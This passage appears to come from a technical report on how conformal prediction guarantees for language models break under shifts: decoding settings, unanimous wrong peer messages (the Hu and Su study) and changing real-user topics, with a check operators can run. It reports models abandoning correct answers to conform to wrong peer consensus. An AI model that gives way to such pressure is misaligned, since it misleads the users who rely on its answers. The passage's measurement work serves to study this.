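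Only the model's behaviour changed here, since the questions and their correct answers stayed the same. The best remedy is to recalibrate at the setting users will get. This takes little work for multiple-choice questions, because the old answer key still applies. For free text, a new setting produces new answers, so someone has to label the claims again.

If the setting varies or is unknown, a developer can calibrate at each setting and use the most cautious threshold, which guarantees coverage at every setting tested. This is the loosest threshold for answer sets and the strictest for a claim filter. With Gemma-2-2B on DBpedia-14, this raised the average set size from 3.5 categories to 6.0. On MMLU-Pro the sets often grew little, but only because they were already large. Qwen2.5-7B returned about six of the ten options even with a threshold calibrated at the correct setting, while the sets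 that excluded too many correct answers had averaged only 3.5 options.

### Pressure to agree

Adding text around a question can also change coverage. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models on multiple-choice questions asked alone. They then asked the same questions with six short messages from other participants, all giving the same wrong answer. In the main test, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a 90% target, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the messages disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

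In one run, the correct answer dropped out of the prediction set for 19.8% of question–model pairs and entered it for 3.2%, so coverage fell by a net 16.6 points.

A wider test with six models showed losses on every kind of task.

| Task | Asked alone | With unanimous wrong messages | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 96.6% | 84.7% | −11.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 85.5% | 70.7% | −14.8 |
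| BIG-Bench Hard (four reasoning tasks) | 90.3% | 65.7% | −24.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option knowledge questions) | 87.7% | 62.3% | −25.4 |

Hu and Su measure each gap from the 90% target, which puts the loss on ARC at only 5.3 points. The loss is more than twice as large when measured from the coverage without messages. Even before any pressure, coverage under the single threshold differed by 11 points between ARC and TruthfulQA.

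They also grouped questions by the probability that the model, when asked alone, gave to the correct answer. These figures come from averaging the predictions of the four main models.

| Questions, from lowest to highest probability | Asked alone | With unanimous wrong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
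| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |

The first column largely follows from the method, because a 90% threshold excludes roughly the tenth of questions with the worst scores. The second column shows that coverage fell most just above the threshold, where a small drop in probability is enough to exclude the correct answer. These groups are useful for diagnosis but can't be the basis of a guarantee, because nobody can place a new question in one of them without knowing its answer.

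With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The models' confidence did not predict these differences. Without the pressuring messages, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave the correct answer almost the same average probability, but the messages lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger and was more confident, reached only 63% coverage.

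Hu and Su treat this shift as a change in the model's behaviour. They define the prompt as the question alone, so every density ratio is 1 and weighting has no effect. This is right for a guarantee about questions. But a language model's input is the whole text, and its response to any given text has not changed. If the prompt includes the added messages, the shift is in the prompts, and weighting fails because, as with tax law, the calibration set contains no prompts of this kind.

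The second description suggests adding such prompts to the calibration set as a remedy. When Hu and Su calibrated on questions with unanimous wrong messages, average coverage returned to 90%. Coverage in the second-lowest group rose from 47% to 84%, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. This works only if the developer knows which prompts contain wrong messages. Software can detect that a prompt includes other participants' answers, but not whether those answers are wrong. A threshold calibrated on all prompts with unanimous messages, both helpful and misleading, could still give too little coverage on the misleading ones.

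The study used artificial messages and didn't measure how often models receive unanimous wrong advice in normal use. It tested messages from supposed peers, not from a user who insists on a mistaken belief.

### Evidence from real users

There is no direct evidence from a live service. The tests of subject shift, reweighting, model settings and social pressure all used stored benchmarks, and most of the shifts were artificial.

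The closest substitute is WildChat+, a dataset Hu and colleagues built from real chatbot users' prompts, with model responses and factuality labels. They found that topics in these prompts changed quickly. Their method updates its density ratios as prompts arrive, using a pool of logistic models that each cover a different period. It needs no labels for new answers, which chatbot operators rarely have. Their paper, *CoFact*, reports better results than earlier methods on WildChat+ and two other collections. The study did not audit coverage in a running service.

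The method's theoretical guarantee also applies only to the average failure rate over a long series of prompts. It bounds the gap between that average and the target, and the bound shrinks as the series and the calibration set grow. Suppose 900 prompts fail 5% of the time, and then 100 prompts on a new topic fail 55% of the time. The overall failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, even though more than half of the answers on the new topic were wrong.

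An operator can check for any of these shifts by labelling a random sample of recent answers. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, a reasonable rule is to recalibrate if at least 16 of 100 answers fail. If the true failure rate has doubled to 20%, this rule detects the change 87% of the time, and if the rate is still 10%, it gives a false alarm 4% of the time. To detect the same change within one topic, the operator needs to label 100 recent answers on that topic.
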